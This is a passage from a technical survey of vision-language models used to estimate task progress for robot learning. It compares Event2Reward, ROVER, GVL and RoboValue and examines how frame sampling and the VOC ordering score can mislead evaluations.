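Event2Reward changes the training labels instead of the frame selection. When a cup has slipped from the gripper and fallen back onto the table, the exact percentage is unclear, but less of the task is done than just before the drop. The labels therefore record comparisons between moments in the same episode. For a drop followed by a recovery, the model pays a penalty of

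$$\ell(t) = \left[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\right]_+^2$$

where pₜ is the estimate at a moment after the drop, pₐ the estimate before the drop, pᵣ the estimate after the recovery and m a safety margin. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Suppose pₐ is 0.50, pᵣ is 0.55 and the margin is 0.10. An estimate of 0.60 while the cup lies on the table costs 0.04, and an estimate of 0.35 costs nothing. Similar rules cover stalls, setbacks without recovery and attempts that make no further progress. Successful episodes without such events keep their time-based labels.

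TimeRewarder gets its examples of backward progress with less effort, by reversing the order of frames in each pair. Without the reversed pairs, it gave too much credit to failed grasps, and robots did much worse at basketball and at pushing the kettle. But reversed video contains only scenes from the original demonstration, so it can't show the cup lying on its side if the cup never fell over on camera. Event2Reward's recordings do include real drops.

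Event2Reward compared labels on four simulated tasks by the robot's success rate, averaged over all of its practice. The average was 19.6% with time-based labels alone. Adding comparisons between whole episodes, much as Robometer does, left it at 19.4%, while adding the event comparisons raised it to 36.7%. When a control experiment kept the same mix of recordings but switched off the penalty for the event comparisons, the average fell to 19.1%, so the gain came from the labels and not from the extra recordings.

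The trained model still made many mistakes. On 46 failed episodes with a setback and no recovery, its estimates satisfied 54% of the marked comparisons, up from 42% when trained on time-based labels alone. A version trained further on comparisons alone satisfied 59%, but its estimates varied by only 0.002 within an average episode, too little to serve as a useful reward.

Labelling events takes little work after the model's general training. For each new task on a real robot, the team marked events in five flawed recordings, which took about one minute in total.

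Event labels teach a model how to respond to a drop in its input, but they don't ensure that the sampled frames include the drop. Event2Reward receives an image of the start, a short run of recent frames and sometimes an image of the goal. During practice it makes estimates repeatedly, so the recent frames for at least one estimate are likely to show a drop. If it were instead queried every 21 seconds on a ten-minute recording, with only a second or two of recent frames each time, it would miss most short drops.

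## Does giving the model more frames make its estimates better?

Sparse sampling misses short events. Adding frames makes the model's input more likely to include a grasp or a drop, but the model may still use that input poorly. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on the same robot videos with up to eight times as many frames. Methods that read the whole video at once became less accurate, even though the largest input would be only about 60,000 tokens at 250 per frame.

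### Three ways to show a model the same episode

Schroeder and colleagues compare three methods. Each asks a general-purpose VLM to describe every frame and then give a percentage.

| Method | Frames in one query | Order |
|---|---|---|
| GVL | The whole sampled episode | Shuffled, after a first frame marked 0% |
| TemporalConcat | The whole sampled episode | Time order |
| ROVER | At most three: the start of the current subtask, the previous frame and the current frame | Time order |

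The test episodes come from RoboCasa, a simulator of home kitchens. The researchers took successful demonstrations, which people had recorded by remote control, and inserted random actions at chosen moments. After the random actions, the robot either stops or moves back to the successful path. The resulting 543 videos cover 27 tasks and include many failures, and the researchers knew exactly when the robot had left the path.

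They could also avoid the t/T label. The simulator records where everything is, so they calculated progress from the distances between gripper and object and between object and destination, with a correction for necessary detours, such as going around an obstacle. With these labels, progress falls when the robot moves away from its goal. Their main score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true progress, which is 1 when the two curves have the same shape, even if the predicted percentages are wrong.

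A second score covers the written descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 compared each description with the simulator's record and flagged false statements, such as a claim that the robot was holding a carrot when it wasn't. The researchers checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 97.5% of them.

### The same videos at 30, 60, 120 and 240 frames

The frame-count test uses about 210 videos, roughly 21 for each of 10 pick-and-place tasks, such as moving an object from the counter to a cabinet. Each video lasts roughly ten seconds, assuming the paper's usual rate of about three frames per second. Schroeder and colleagues sampled every video at four frame counts. The duration and the robot's behaviour stay the same, and only the frame spacing changes.

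| Frames per video | Frame spacing in a 10-second video | Image tokens in one whole-video query | Image tokens in one ROVER query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.34 s | 7,500 | up to 750 |
| 60 | 0.17 s | 15,000 | up to 750 |
| 120 | 0.08 s | 30,000 | up to 750 |
| 240 | 0.04 s | 60,000 | up to 750 |

GVL and TemporalConcat both got markedly worse as the number of frames rose. Their progress estimates correlated less with true progress, and more of their frame descriptions contained a false statement. ROVER, which never uses more than three frames per query, was far less affected. These results appear in plots without exact values.

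The extra frames gave the models very little new information. By the sampling formula, 30 frames already catch anything that lasts at least 0.34 seconds in a ten-second episode. Using 240 frames can therefore add only shorter events, and few grasps or placements are that fast. The test measures the drawbacks of extra frames when they have almost no benefit. Extra frames would reveal more in a ten-minute episode, where 30 frames miss most one-second events.

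Answer length also changed with the number of images. GVL and TemporalConcat must write a description and a percentage for every frame, so 240 frames require 240 of each. ROVER also describes every frame, but it spreads the descriptions over many short queries. The accuracy loss could therefore come from the number of images, the length of the answer, or both. The same uncertainty applies to the GVL result from Gumbsch and colleagues, who reduced the number of frames and descriptions at the same time.

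Rounding is a less likely cause. The models give whole percentages, so if progress rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 240 frames, or about 0.4 points per frame, many neighbouring frames get the same value. But rounding changes each value by at most half a point, which hardly affects a Pearson correlation.

### Where the errors occur

In their main test, Schroeder and colleagues gave the models 30 frames for short tasks and 60 for longer ones. They then split the results of the two whole-video methods by the number of frames the model was reasoning over: 0 to 10, 10 to 20, or 20 to 30. They also split them by what the robot was doing, which was one of three things:

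- following the successful path (expert states);
- carrying out random actions (non-expert states);
- moving back towards the successful path (interpolating states).

Both methods did worse on non-expert states, especially once the context held more than 10 frames. False statements followed a similar pattern. In videos where the robot completed the task almost as an expert would, all three methods had similar error rates.

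Ten frames may not be a fixed limit, because three groups are too few to show exactly where accuracy starts to fall, and another model might stay accurate with more. Since a short video has only 30 frames, the groups presumably reflect how far into the input the model was when it gave an estimate. For TemporalConcat, frames deep in the input are also late in the episode, when the robot may already have gone wrong, and this could account for some of the drop in accuracy. GVL's shuffling should remove that link, but GVL also did worse past 10 frames, so lateness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

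A test that uses only successful demonstrations could easily miss the harm from extra frames, because steadily rising progress estimates fit a clean success but are wrong when the robot wanders into non-expert states.

Schroeder and colleagues also measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the frame number, and the results support this reading. This correlation should weaken as the robot spends more of an episode on random actions. ROVER's correlation fell, as did that of the true progress values, but GVL's and TemporalConcat's stayed about the same.

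### Reports of events that never happened

The researchers also tested whether the models' descriptions contained enough information to answer simple questions about an episode, such as "Did the robot drop the potato? If so, when?" For all three methods, GPT-4.5 answered using only the frame descriptions, so differences in the answers should mostly come from the descriptions.

Recall is the share of real events that the answers report, and precision is the share of reported events that really happened. GVL and TemporalConcat had a recall of nearly 100% but a precision of only 20 to 50%, depending on the type of task.

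A method that answered "yes" to every question would get similar numbers. The pick-and-place videos are divided into seven equal groups by how far the robot gets. It touches the object in five groups, picks it up in four and places it at the destination in one. A fourth question asks about drops, which can happen only after the robot has picked the object up. Always answering "yes" would give 100% recall and 36% to 50% precision, depending on how many videos include a drop. The high recall of the whole-video methods is therefore little evidence that they noticed the events.

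ROVER answered significantly more questions correctly in every group of tasks. Even when GVL correctly reported an event, it was much more likely than ROVER to place it too early.

Such mistakes would be a serious problem in a progress estimator. If the model wrongly describes the gripper as holding the mug, it will probably count the grasp as progress, and a robot that learns from the estimate is rewarded for reaching towards the mug and missing. Schroeder and colleagues think that errors in the descriptions cause the errors in the percentages, because the model writes the description first and the two kinds of error rise together. That is plausible, but both could also have a common cause, such as a bias towards predicting success.

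### Why might extra frames do harm?

Schroeder and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is redundancy. When frames are 0.04 seconds apart, most look almost the same as their neighbours, so the model has to find a slight change, such as the gripper losing contact with a cup, among hundreds of images that show nothing new.

The other explanation is that VLMs are biased toward progress estimates that rise with time, which would account for the rising percentages that Ma and colleagues got from unshuffled frames. A long ordered sequence gives the model many chances to continue that pattern instead of basing its estimates on the details of each new frame.

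This second explanation fits TemporalConcat better than GVL, since GVL hides the frame order. Yet GVL also reported events that hadn't happened. Perhaps the instruction alone creates a similar expectation. A model told that the task is to put a mug in a cupboard may mistake a gripper near the mug for one holding it. None of the experiments tests this directly.

The best evidence that long inputs cause the problem comes from a reduced version of ROVER that keeps the three-frame window but doesn't divide the task into subtasks. Like TemporalConcat, it receives frames in time order and could just write rising numbers, but it did significantly better. On short tasks, such as switching an appliance on or off, it matched or beat GVL. A short input therefore seems to weaken the tendency to write rising numbers, even without shuffling. But this comparison has the same weakness as the frame-count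 test, because a short window also means a short answer for each query.

One frame is too little input, as GVL's collapse on single-frame queries showed. ROVER's window avoids this problem by including a starting frame for comparison, along with the description and percentage the model gave for the previous frame. This context lets the model keep its estimates on one scale without seeing the whole episode again.

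### Why more images helped GVL

An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. Ma and colleagues found that GVL improved when they added solved examples to the query. They tested up to five examples on 13 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 500 episodes per task. Average VOC rose steadily with each added example, up to all five, which together added 150 images.

The two experiments both put more images into a query, but they differ in nearly everything else.

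| | Frame-count test | Solved-example test |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Schroeder and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| What the extra images show | The same episode in smaller time steps | Other episodes, with correct percentages |
| Largest number of images | 240 | About 180, including the episode to be scored |
| Percentages the model must write | Up to 240 | 30 |
| Test episodes | Simulated, mostly incomplete attempts | Real demonstrations by people |
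| Score | Correlation with distance-based progress | VOC |
| Effect of more images | Markedly worse | Steadily better |

A solved example shows the model what 40% or 80% of a task looks like and how to format the answer, which extra frames of the same episode cannot do. It also doesn't lengthen the answer, since the model still writes 30 percentages. If long answers cause part of the harm in the frame-count test, solved examples would avoid that part.

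Some of the gain may come from fewer unusable answers rather than better understanding of the video. Ma and colleagues plot answers that refuse the task or break the required format as a VOC of -1. If one answer in ten were unusable and the rest averaged 0.60, the overall average would be 0.44, and fixing the format alone would raise it to 0.60. Ma and colleagues give a similar reason for the smaller gain from examples of a different task, which still show the model the format and a general idea of progress.

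The solved-example test also couldn't reveal the problem that ROVER's tests found, because it scored successful demonstrations by the order of their frames. A model that overlooked mistakes or reported a grasp too early could still do well. In the failure-rich videos, long inputs hurt estimates most where the robot left the successful path. The GVL prompt used on those videos had no solved examples, so adding a few might offset the harm from extra frames.

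More images don't help every model, even when the images come with answers. In the OpenGVL test on door-opening videos, solved examples helped the larger Gemma model but not the smaller one, possibly because larger models are better at using a long input.

### Do the results hold for other models and real robots?

The main ROVER results come from Gemini-1.5-Pro, a 2024 model. Schroeder and colleagues also compared the three methods on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro-Preview and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and ROVER performed best with each. The advantage of short inputs therefore isn't limited to one model, but this comparison didn't include the increase from 30 to 240 frames. Newer models may well handle more frames before their estimates get worse.

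The researchers also ran GVL and ROVER on 1,000 real videos from Open X-Embodiment. Their GVL scores were close to the original ones on well-known datasets, with 0.76 against 0.74 on RT-1 and 0.46 against 0.51 on Bridge, another large collection of demonstrations. GVL's poor results in the kitchens were therefore probably not caused by an error in reproducing the method. The scores differed much more on some low-quality datasets.

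With Gemini-1.5-Pro, ROVER scored higher than GVL on all of these real datasets, including 0.72 against 0.46 on Bridge. However, these scores compare the progress estimates with the frame number. ROVER receives the frames in time order along with its last percentage, so it could score higher by simply raising its estimate over time, which would make it useless on failures. The simulated videos are better evidence because their detours are known.

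Chen and colleagues tested how the answer word, the scoring formula and the chat formatting affect their method, TOPReward, but they did not test the number of frames. Such a test could have separated the effect of many images from the effect of a long answer, because TOPReward reads the probability of a single word, so its answer is the same length for eight frames as for 240. Wrapping the same question in a chat template cut the average VOC of Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.95 to 0.50 on three datasets. A fair test of frame count therefore has to keep the prompt's wording and formatting the same.

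Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on eight frames at a time. For their comparison, Chen and colleagues ran it with 15 evenly spaced frames per episode, and it reached a VOC of 0.84 on Open X-Embodiment. If all 15 frames went into one query, the model could handle nearly twice as many frames as it was trained on, at least for successful episodes. But without a run at eight frames on the same data, we can't tell whether the extra frames helped or hurt.

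### The trade-off in a long episode

ROVER's simulated videos last about 10 to 20 seconds, and the frame-count test uses the shorter ones. The tradeoff changes in a ten-minute episode, where raising the frame budget from 30 to 240 reduces the frame spacing from 21 seconds to 2.5 seconds and raises the chance of catching a one-second event from 5% to 40%. Neighbouring frames are also less redundant than in the short videos, because a robot can do a lot in 2.5 seconds. But the query still contains 240 images, and a method like GVL still has to describe each one.

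Whether a larger frame budget is worthwhile probably depends on the events in the task. When an event leaves a lasting trace, such as a plate set on a shelf, extra frames mainly help the model estimate when it happened. For a button press that leaves no trace, they help only if the model can find the one useful frame among 240, and ROVER's tests give reason to doubt that a model queried on the whole video would do so reliably.

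## What does a temporal-ordering score measure, and what can it hide?

Many results for progress estimators depend on VOC or a similar score that compares the estimates with frame order. Good estimators get a high VOC on successful episodes, but so do several kinds of bad ones. Budzianowski and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

### Computing VOC by hand

Ma and colleagues, who introduced VOC, define it as

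$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank-correlation}\big(\text{argsort}(v_1, \ldots, v_T),\ (1, \ldots, T)\big)$$

where vₜ is the predicted progress at frame t, and argsort lists the frame numbers from the lowest prediction to the highest. If no two predictions are equal, the usual rank correlation (Spearman's) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position when the frames are sorted by predicted progress. The table works through six frames of the mug task, for a model that gives too much credit for opening the door.

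| Frame | Scene | Predicted progress | Rank of prediction | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door closed, mug on counter | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Door open | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Gripper reaching for mug | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Gripper holding mug | 30% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Mug on shelf | 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Door closed, mug inside | 90% | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6, so VOC is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

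Budzianowski and colleagues also allow Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of frames. Here 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order and two are not, so the score is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. The same six predictions score 0.83 or 0.73 depending on the formula, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

### A model that only counts frames

A program that ignores the images and returns 1% for the first frame, 2% for the second and so on has a VOC of exactly 1. It gets the same score whether the robot puts a mug away or knocks it off the counter.

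VLMs come close to doing this when they see frames in time order. Ma and colleagues tested GVL on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, recording 1,000 attempts at each task, about half of them successful. Without shuffling the frames, VOC scores were distributed largely the same way for successes and failures. With shuffling, successes mostly scored high, while failures scored anywhere in the range.

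Shuffling made VOC usable as a success check, though not a very accurate one. Ma and colleagues classified 71% of attempts correctly by counting those with a VOC above 0.5 as successes. Precision and recall were also 71%, so if half the attempts succeeded, about 29% of the failures passed the check. Including one solved example in the query raised accuracy to 75%.

They also paired videos from 13 tasks with the instructions for all 13. With shuffled frames, the correct instruction gave the highest VOC for nine tasks, and the model refused to answer for many mismatched pairs. With ordered frames, VOC was high regardless of the instruction. Budzianowski and colleagues later repeated the check without shuffling on newer closed models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, and found the same dependence on frame order.

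Shuffling the frames doesn't fully solve the problem. In the kitchen videos by Schroeder and colleagues, shuffled GVL's estimates followed the frame number about equally closely regardless of how many random actions the robot took. A model can sometimes work out the order of shuffled frames from small changes in the arm's position, without judging how much of the task is done. That could explain the result, but Schroeder and colleagues didn't test it.

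Ma and colleagues found that shuffled GVL's VOC did respond to failure, which is hard to reconcile with the finding from the kitchen videos. But the failures in their study came from a trained robot that often got stuck or repeated itself, while those in the kitchen videos were random movements. GVL's response to failure may depend on what the failure looks like.

### Correct order, wrong values

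Large errors in the predicted values may barely affect VOC. Suppose progress rises evenly from 0 to 100% over 30 frames, and a model adds 30 points to every estimate, capping them at 100%. The last nine frames get 100%, and the rest are in the correct order. VOC is 0.99, although MAE is 25 points. A robot that stops when the estimate reaches 100% would stop with 28% of the task left.

The opposite error is an estimate that hardly changes. If it rises only from 50% to 52%, but each value is higher than the last, VOC is 1, even though the estimate would be almost useless as a reward.

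Feng and colleagues therefore report a second score, which measures how finely a model's estimates are graded and ignores their order. On simulated tasks that were new to their own model, ProcVLM, the two scores ranked the other models differently. Robometer's estimates were finer than Robo-Dopamine's (6.7 against 4.6), but their order was less accurate (a VOC of 0.53 against 0.72). Feng and colleagues gave both models short runs of shuffled frames, which neither was designed for, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

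Their tests on real robots show a more serious mismatch between VOC and the ability to locate faults. They measured VOC on successful episodes and fault-location error on failed ones. Of the four models they ran without task-specific examples, Robo-Dopamine had by far the highest VOC (0.91) but also the largest error (0.23), while Robometer had the lowest VOC (0.41) and the smallest error (0.12).

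### Missed events and chance

VOC uses only the sampled frames, so an event between them can't lower the score. When a sampled frame does show a setback, a model can lose points for estimating progress correctly. Suppose the robot drops the mug just before the fourth of six frames, then picks it up and finishes the task. An accurate model might estimate progress at 0, 20, 40, 10, 60 and 100%. Those estimates have a VOC of 0.83, the same as the inaccurate model's in the worked example, while the frame-counting program still scores 1.

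If the fourth frame had come a moment later, with the mug back in the gripper, the accurate estimator would also have scored 1. In a ten-minute episode sampled at 30 frames, a two-second slip has only a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, so an otherwise accurate estimator would get a perfect score about nine times out of ten. With a fixed number of frames, a longer episode can score higher simply because the sample misses its setbacks. MAE also misses these setbacks, because it compares values at the same sampled frames.

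The number of frames also determines how much a score can vary by luck. If a model guesses at random, its VOC averages 0 over many episodes, but the score for a single episode has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of frames.

| Frames | Standard error, one episode | Standard error, average of 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
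| 30 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If a model guesses at random on 30 frames, about one episode in 20 will have a VOC above 0.36 or below −0.36. A single score of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow the task. Averages over many episodes are more reliable. GVL's median VOC on the 250 two-armed tasks was 0.12, which a single episode could easily reach by chance. But Ma and colleagues scored 500 episodes, and more than 60% had a positive VOC, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

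OpenGVL averages each score over 50 episodes of 15 frames each. With no solved examples, the smallest Qwen model scored between −0.02 and 0.00 on the four datasets, which is what random guessing would produce.

The formula assumes that the model's errors at different frames are unrelated, but neighbouring frames look alike and tend to get similar estimates. Estimates that drift slowly up or down for reasons unrelated to task progress can still correlate strongly with time, so chance probably affects the score more than the table suggests. Adding more near-identical frames doesn't reduce the effect of chance much.

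### Tied predictions

GVL estimates progress in whole percentages, which allow only 101 different values. An episode with more than 101 frames must therefore repeat some values, and shorter episodes often do too. Feng and colleagues note that models tend to use a few coarse values when they write numbers as text.

The effect on VOC depends on how the code ranks equal predictions. Standard statistical practice is to give them their average rank. The published formula instead uses argsort and doesn't specify an order for ties. Many sorting routines keep equal values in their input order, so if the predictions have already been put back in time order, every tie counts as correctly ordered.

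| Six predictions, in time order | VOC with average ranks | VOC with ties kept in time order |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | Undefined | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | −0.88 | −0.54 |

In the first row, a model that predicts 50% every time gets a perfect score. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by correlating the predicted values directly with time and giving constant predictions a score of 0.

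Unavoidable repeats in long videos affect the score much less. If an estimate rises evenly through all 101 values over 240 frames, its VOC with average ranks is still above 0.99. The score is most inflated when an estimate stays flat for much of the episode, as happens with a model that only distinguishes finished from unfinished tasks. Checking a published VOC would require recomputing it with average ranks.

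### The case for VOC

VOC is popular because it needs no frame-by-frame progress labels, so researchers can score a model on any collection of successful demonstrations. Ma and colleagues used it on 1,000 videos from 50 datasets.

They also have some evidence that VOC predicts usefulness. They trained robots on human demonstrations of seven real tasks, once with every moment weighted equally and once with GVL's estimates as weights. In the second case, the weight of each step was proportional to

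$$\exp\big(\tau\,(v_{k+1} - v_k)\big)$$

so steps with a large rise in estimated progress counted more, to a degree set by the constant τ. The table lists the tasks by VOC. The robot made ten attempts at each task, and some scores include partial credit.

| Task | Average VOC | Score without GVL | Score with GVL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
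| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

GVL helped or made no difference on the five tasks with a VOC above 0.4, and it hurt on the two with a VOC below 0.2. The rank correlation between VOC and the change in score is 0.64. But with only seven tasks, the standard error from chance is 0.41, and a change of one or two successes in ten attempts could be luck. The pattern among the five tasks with higher VOCs is weak, since the dress task had the second-highest VOC and its score didn't improve.

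The results support using VOC as a warning sign. Ma and colleagues blame the two bad outcomes on the overhead camera, which didn't show enough detail to judge progress with the drawer or the gears. A low VOC on successful demonstrations would have revealed that problem before anyone trained a robot.

VOC can flag bad data for similar reasons. Datasets that people recorded by remote control with fairly fixed cameras tended to score well. RoboNet, a collection of largely automatic robot movements, averaged −0.85. This is probably because many answers were unusable and counted as −1. Random guessing averages 0, so a score this low would otherwise mean that GVL put almost every video in reverse order. When Schroeder and colleagues ran GVL on RoboNet, they got −0.21.

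Ma and colleagues also limit VOC to tasks whose frames have one correct order. They name wiping and stirring as tasks where the score may not work. Halfway through stirring a pot, the spoon may be where it was at the start, so even a person couldn't sort the frames. Many long tasks include repetitive motion like this.

### Playing the video backwards

RoboValue, a benchmark from October 2026, has two scores designed to detect what ordinary VOC misses. It covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 of them simulated, and its test recordings include mistakes, repairs and repeated actions as well as clean successes.

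For the first score, Cycle-VOC, Liu and colleagues play a successful episode forward and then backward as one continuous video. In the mug task, the robot puts the mug in the cupboard and then appears to take it out again. Estimated progress should rise until the turning point and fall after it. The score is

$$\text{Cycle-VOC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\rho_{\text{forward}} + \rho_{\text{backward}}\right)$$

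where ρ_forward is 1 if estimates always rise in the first half, and ρ_backward is 1 if they always fall in the second. A frame-counting program gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

A model can pass this test without memory. If it judges each frame separately, it gives every frame the same value in both directions, so its Cycle-VOC equals its ordinary VOC. For example, LIV, an older model that compares single images with the instruction, scores 0.08 on both.

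The second score, Memory-VOC, uses the ordinary formula on longer episodes in which similar scenes recur because the robot repeats an action or returns to an earlier position after finishing more of the task. The current image alone isn't enough to judge progress in these episodes. But time passes steadily in them, so a frame-counting program gets a perfect score. Liu and colleagues therefore say that Memory-VOC alone doesn't prove that a model uses its history.

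The table shows both scores next to ordinary VOC. These values are calculated for the frame counter and measured for the models. The last column comes from a separate test on failed attempts. Models marked with an asterisk had one demonstration of each task.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Failure test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 33% |
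| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 27% |
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 28% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B* | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 39% |
| ProcVLM* | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 25% |
| RoboFAC | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 34% |

TOPReward and Robo-Dopamine have almost the same VOC but opposite weaknesses. TOPReward has a high Memory-VOC but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25. If it scored as well on the forward half as on ordinary VOC, it averaged about −0.43 on the backward half, so its estimates mostly kept rising while the robot undid its work. Robo-Dopamine follows the reversal well but loses track of progress when scenes recur, and so does Robometer.

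TOPReward's true-or-false question may account for part of its result. Once the forward half has played, the video arguably shows a completed task, even if the robot then appears to take the mug out again. TOPReward's Cycle-VOC was also more than twice as high, at 0.54, on a different type of robot.

Only GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora score above 0.8 on all three measures. Flora is a model trained to grade partly finished tasks from the video so far. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to remember completed steps and to lower its estimate when work was undone, so its scores reflect the prompt as well as the model.

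### Mistakes and changed instructions

High scores on all three measures still don't mean that a model handles failure well. For the failure test, Liu and colleagues recorded sets of attempts that start with the same mistake. The robot then carries on without fixing it, repairs it, or tries to repair it and fails. Estimates should fall during the mistake. Afterwards they should:

- not rise overall if the robot carries on regardless;
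- rise both during and after a successful repair;
- rise during an unsuccessful repair, then fall once it has clearly failed.

A model passes an attempt only if its estimates move in the right direction at every stage. A model that chose each direction by coin flip would pass about 17% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33% despite its near-perfect VOC. RoboFAC passed slightly more with a VOC of only 0.20, and TOPReward did no better than chance.

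VOC tests also normally give the model the correct instruction, so a high score doesn't show that the model used it. Liu and colleagues tested this by pairing successful videos with the original instruction and four altered versions, which changed the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. The original instruction produced a larger rise in estimated progress than any of the four altered versions in 70% of episodes for Flora and 47% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but in only 1% for Robo-Dopamine 2.0. Changing the instruction usually left Robo-Dopamine's estimate unchanged. The model also receives a demonstration of the task, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it compares the robot with that demonstration and largely ignores the text. Such a model could accurately track a robot putting away a mug and still report full progress when the instruction was to put away a plate.

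## How do the scores change from episodes of seconds to episodes of minutes?

Progress estimates were worse on longer episodes in one comparison and better in another. GVL had an average VOC of 0.74 on RT-1, which belongs to a pool of mostly short tasks for one-armed robots, and a median VOC of 0.12 on 250 longer tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-5 made smaller errors on videos averaging 48 seconds than on videos averaging 22 seconds. In both comparisons, the longer episodes also differed from the shorter ones in camera, setting and task, any of which could explain the change.

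### What a clean test needs

A clean test would group episodes by duration and score each group twice, once with a fixed number of frames per episode and once with a fixed frame rate. The groups should have the same robot, camera, type of task and proportion of failed attempts. For example, a robot could put away one dish in 20 seconds, six dishes in two minutes or 30 dishes in ten minutes.

| Episode | Dishes | Frame spacing with 30 frames | Frames at 1 per second |
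|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 0.7 s | 21 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 4.1 s | 121 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 20.7 s | 601 |

With 30 frames per episode, longer episodes have wider gaps between frames but the input stays the same size, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that the sample missed events. Sampling at one frame per second keeps the spacing fixed and makes the input longer, so a drop there would suggest that the model has trouble with long inputs. If accuracy dropped in both runs, the cause could also be something else that grows with the episode, such as the number of dishes the model must track.

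With a fixed number of frames, long episodes are harder mainly because more happens in them. If a very slow robot took ten minutes to put away a single dish, 30 evenly spaced frames would show the same scenes as 30 from a 20-second version, so GVL should score about the same on both. A clean test should therefore report the number of subtasks as well as the duration.

MAE can fall as episodes get longer, even if the model keeps making the same mistake. If it miscounts by one dish, its estimate is off by 17 percentage points in the six-dish episode but by only 3 points in the 30-dish episode. VOC can also be misleadingly high for long episodes when the frame budget is fixed, because widely spaced frames miss more setbacks.

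Each group also needs enough episodes. If VOC has a standard deviation of 0.4 across episodes, each group needs about 130 episodes for a difference of 0.1 between group means to equal two standard errors.

### Four comparisons

Four sets of experiments let us compare shorter and longer episodes, though none isolated the effect of duration. Three come from the work on GVL, ROVER and R2VLM. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth. It presents PRIMO R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it gives a percentage, and compares it with other models on four datasets.

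The table shows some of the main results. Higher is better for VOC, and lower is better for MAE.

| Tested by | Method | Frames per query | Shorter episodes | Longer episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GVL | 30 | RT-1, one arm: average VOC 0.74 | 250 two-armed tasks: median VOC 0.12 |
| Schroeder and colleagues | GVL | 30 or 60 | Single-action tasks, about 10 s: plotted without exact values | Composite tasks, about 20 s: plotted without exact values |
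| Schroeder and colleagues | ROVER | Up to 3 | Same tasks: plotted without exact values | Same tasks: plotted without exact values |
| Liu and colleagues | PRIMO R1 | 32, plus the first and current images | AgiBot, 1 to 16 subtasks: MAE 12.3 | Behavior, 4 to 76 subtasks: MAE 12.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32, plus the first and current images | AgiBot: MAE 22.0 | Behavior: MAE 20.5 |
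| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Up to 32 | Ego4D, average 22 s: MAE 25.0 | ALFRED, average 48 s: MAE 18.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R2VLM | 4 | Ego4D: MAE 19.3 | ALFRED: MAE 2.2 |

Only GVL shows a large drop on longer episodes. PRIMO R1's error barely changes, and three of the other results improve.

### GVL on one-armed and two-armed robots

Ma and colleagues call the two-armed tasks considerably longer than those in Open X-Embodiment, the pool that includes RT-1, but they give no durations in seconds. GVL usually uses 30 frames per video, which keeps the number of frames fixed, but the two-armed tasks also require finer handling, such as hanging a T-shirt on a rack, and the main results use a camera that looks straight down. RT-1's score of 0.74 is an average and the two-armed score of 0.12 is a median, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of the gap.

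GVL's scores also vary widely within Open X-Embodiment. The table shows averages over 20 videos per dataset, first with Gemini-1.5-Pro and then with GPT-4o.

| Dataset | VOC with Gemini-1.5-Pro | VOC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, opening a fridge | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| University of Tokyo, two-armed xArm | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| BC-Z | 0.43 | 0.18 |
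| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DROID | −0.01 | not listed |
| CMU Play Fusion | −0.34 | 0.42 |
| UIUC D3Field | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 |

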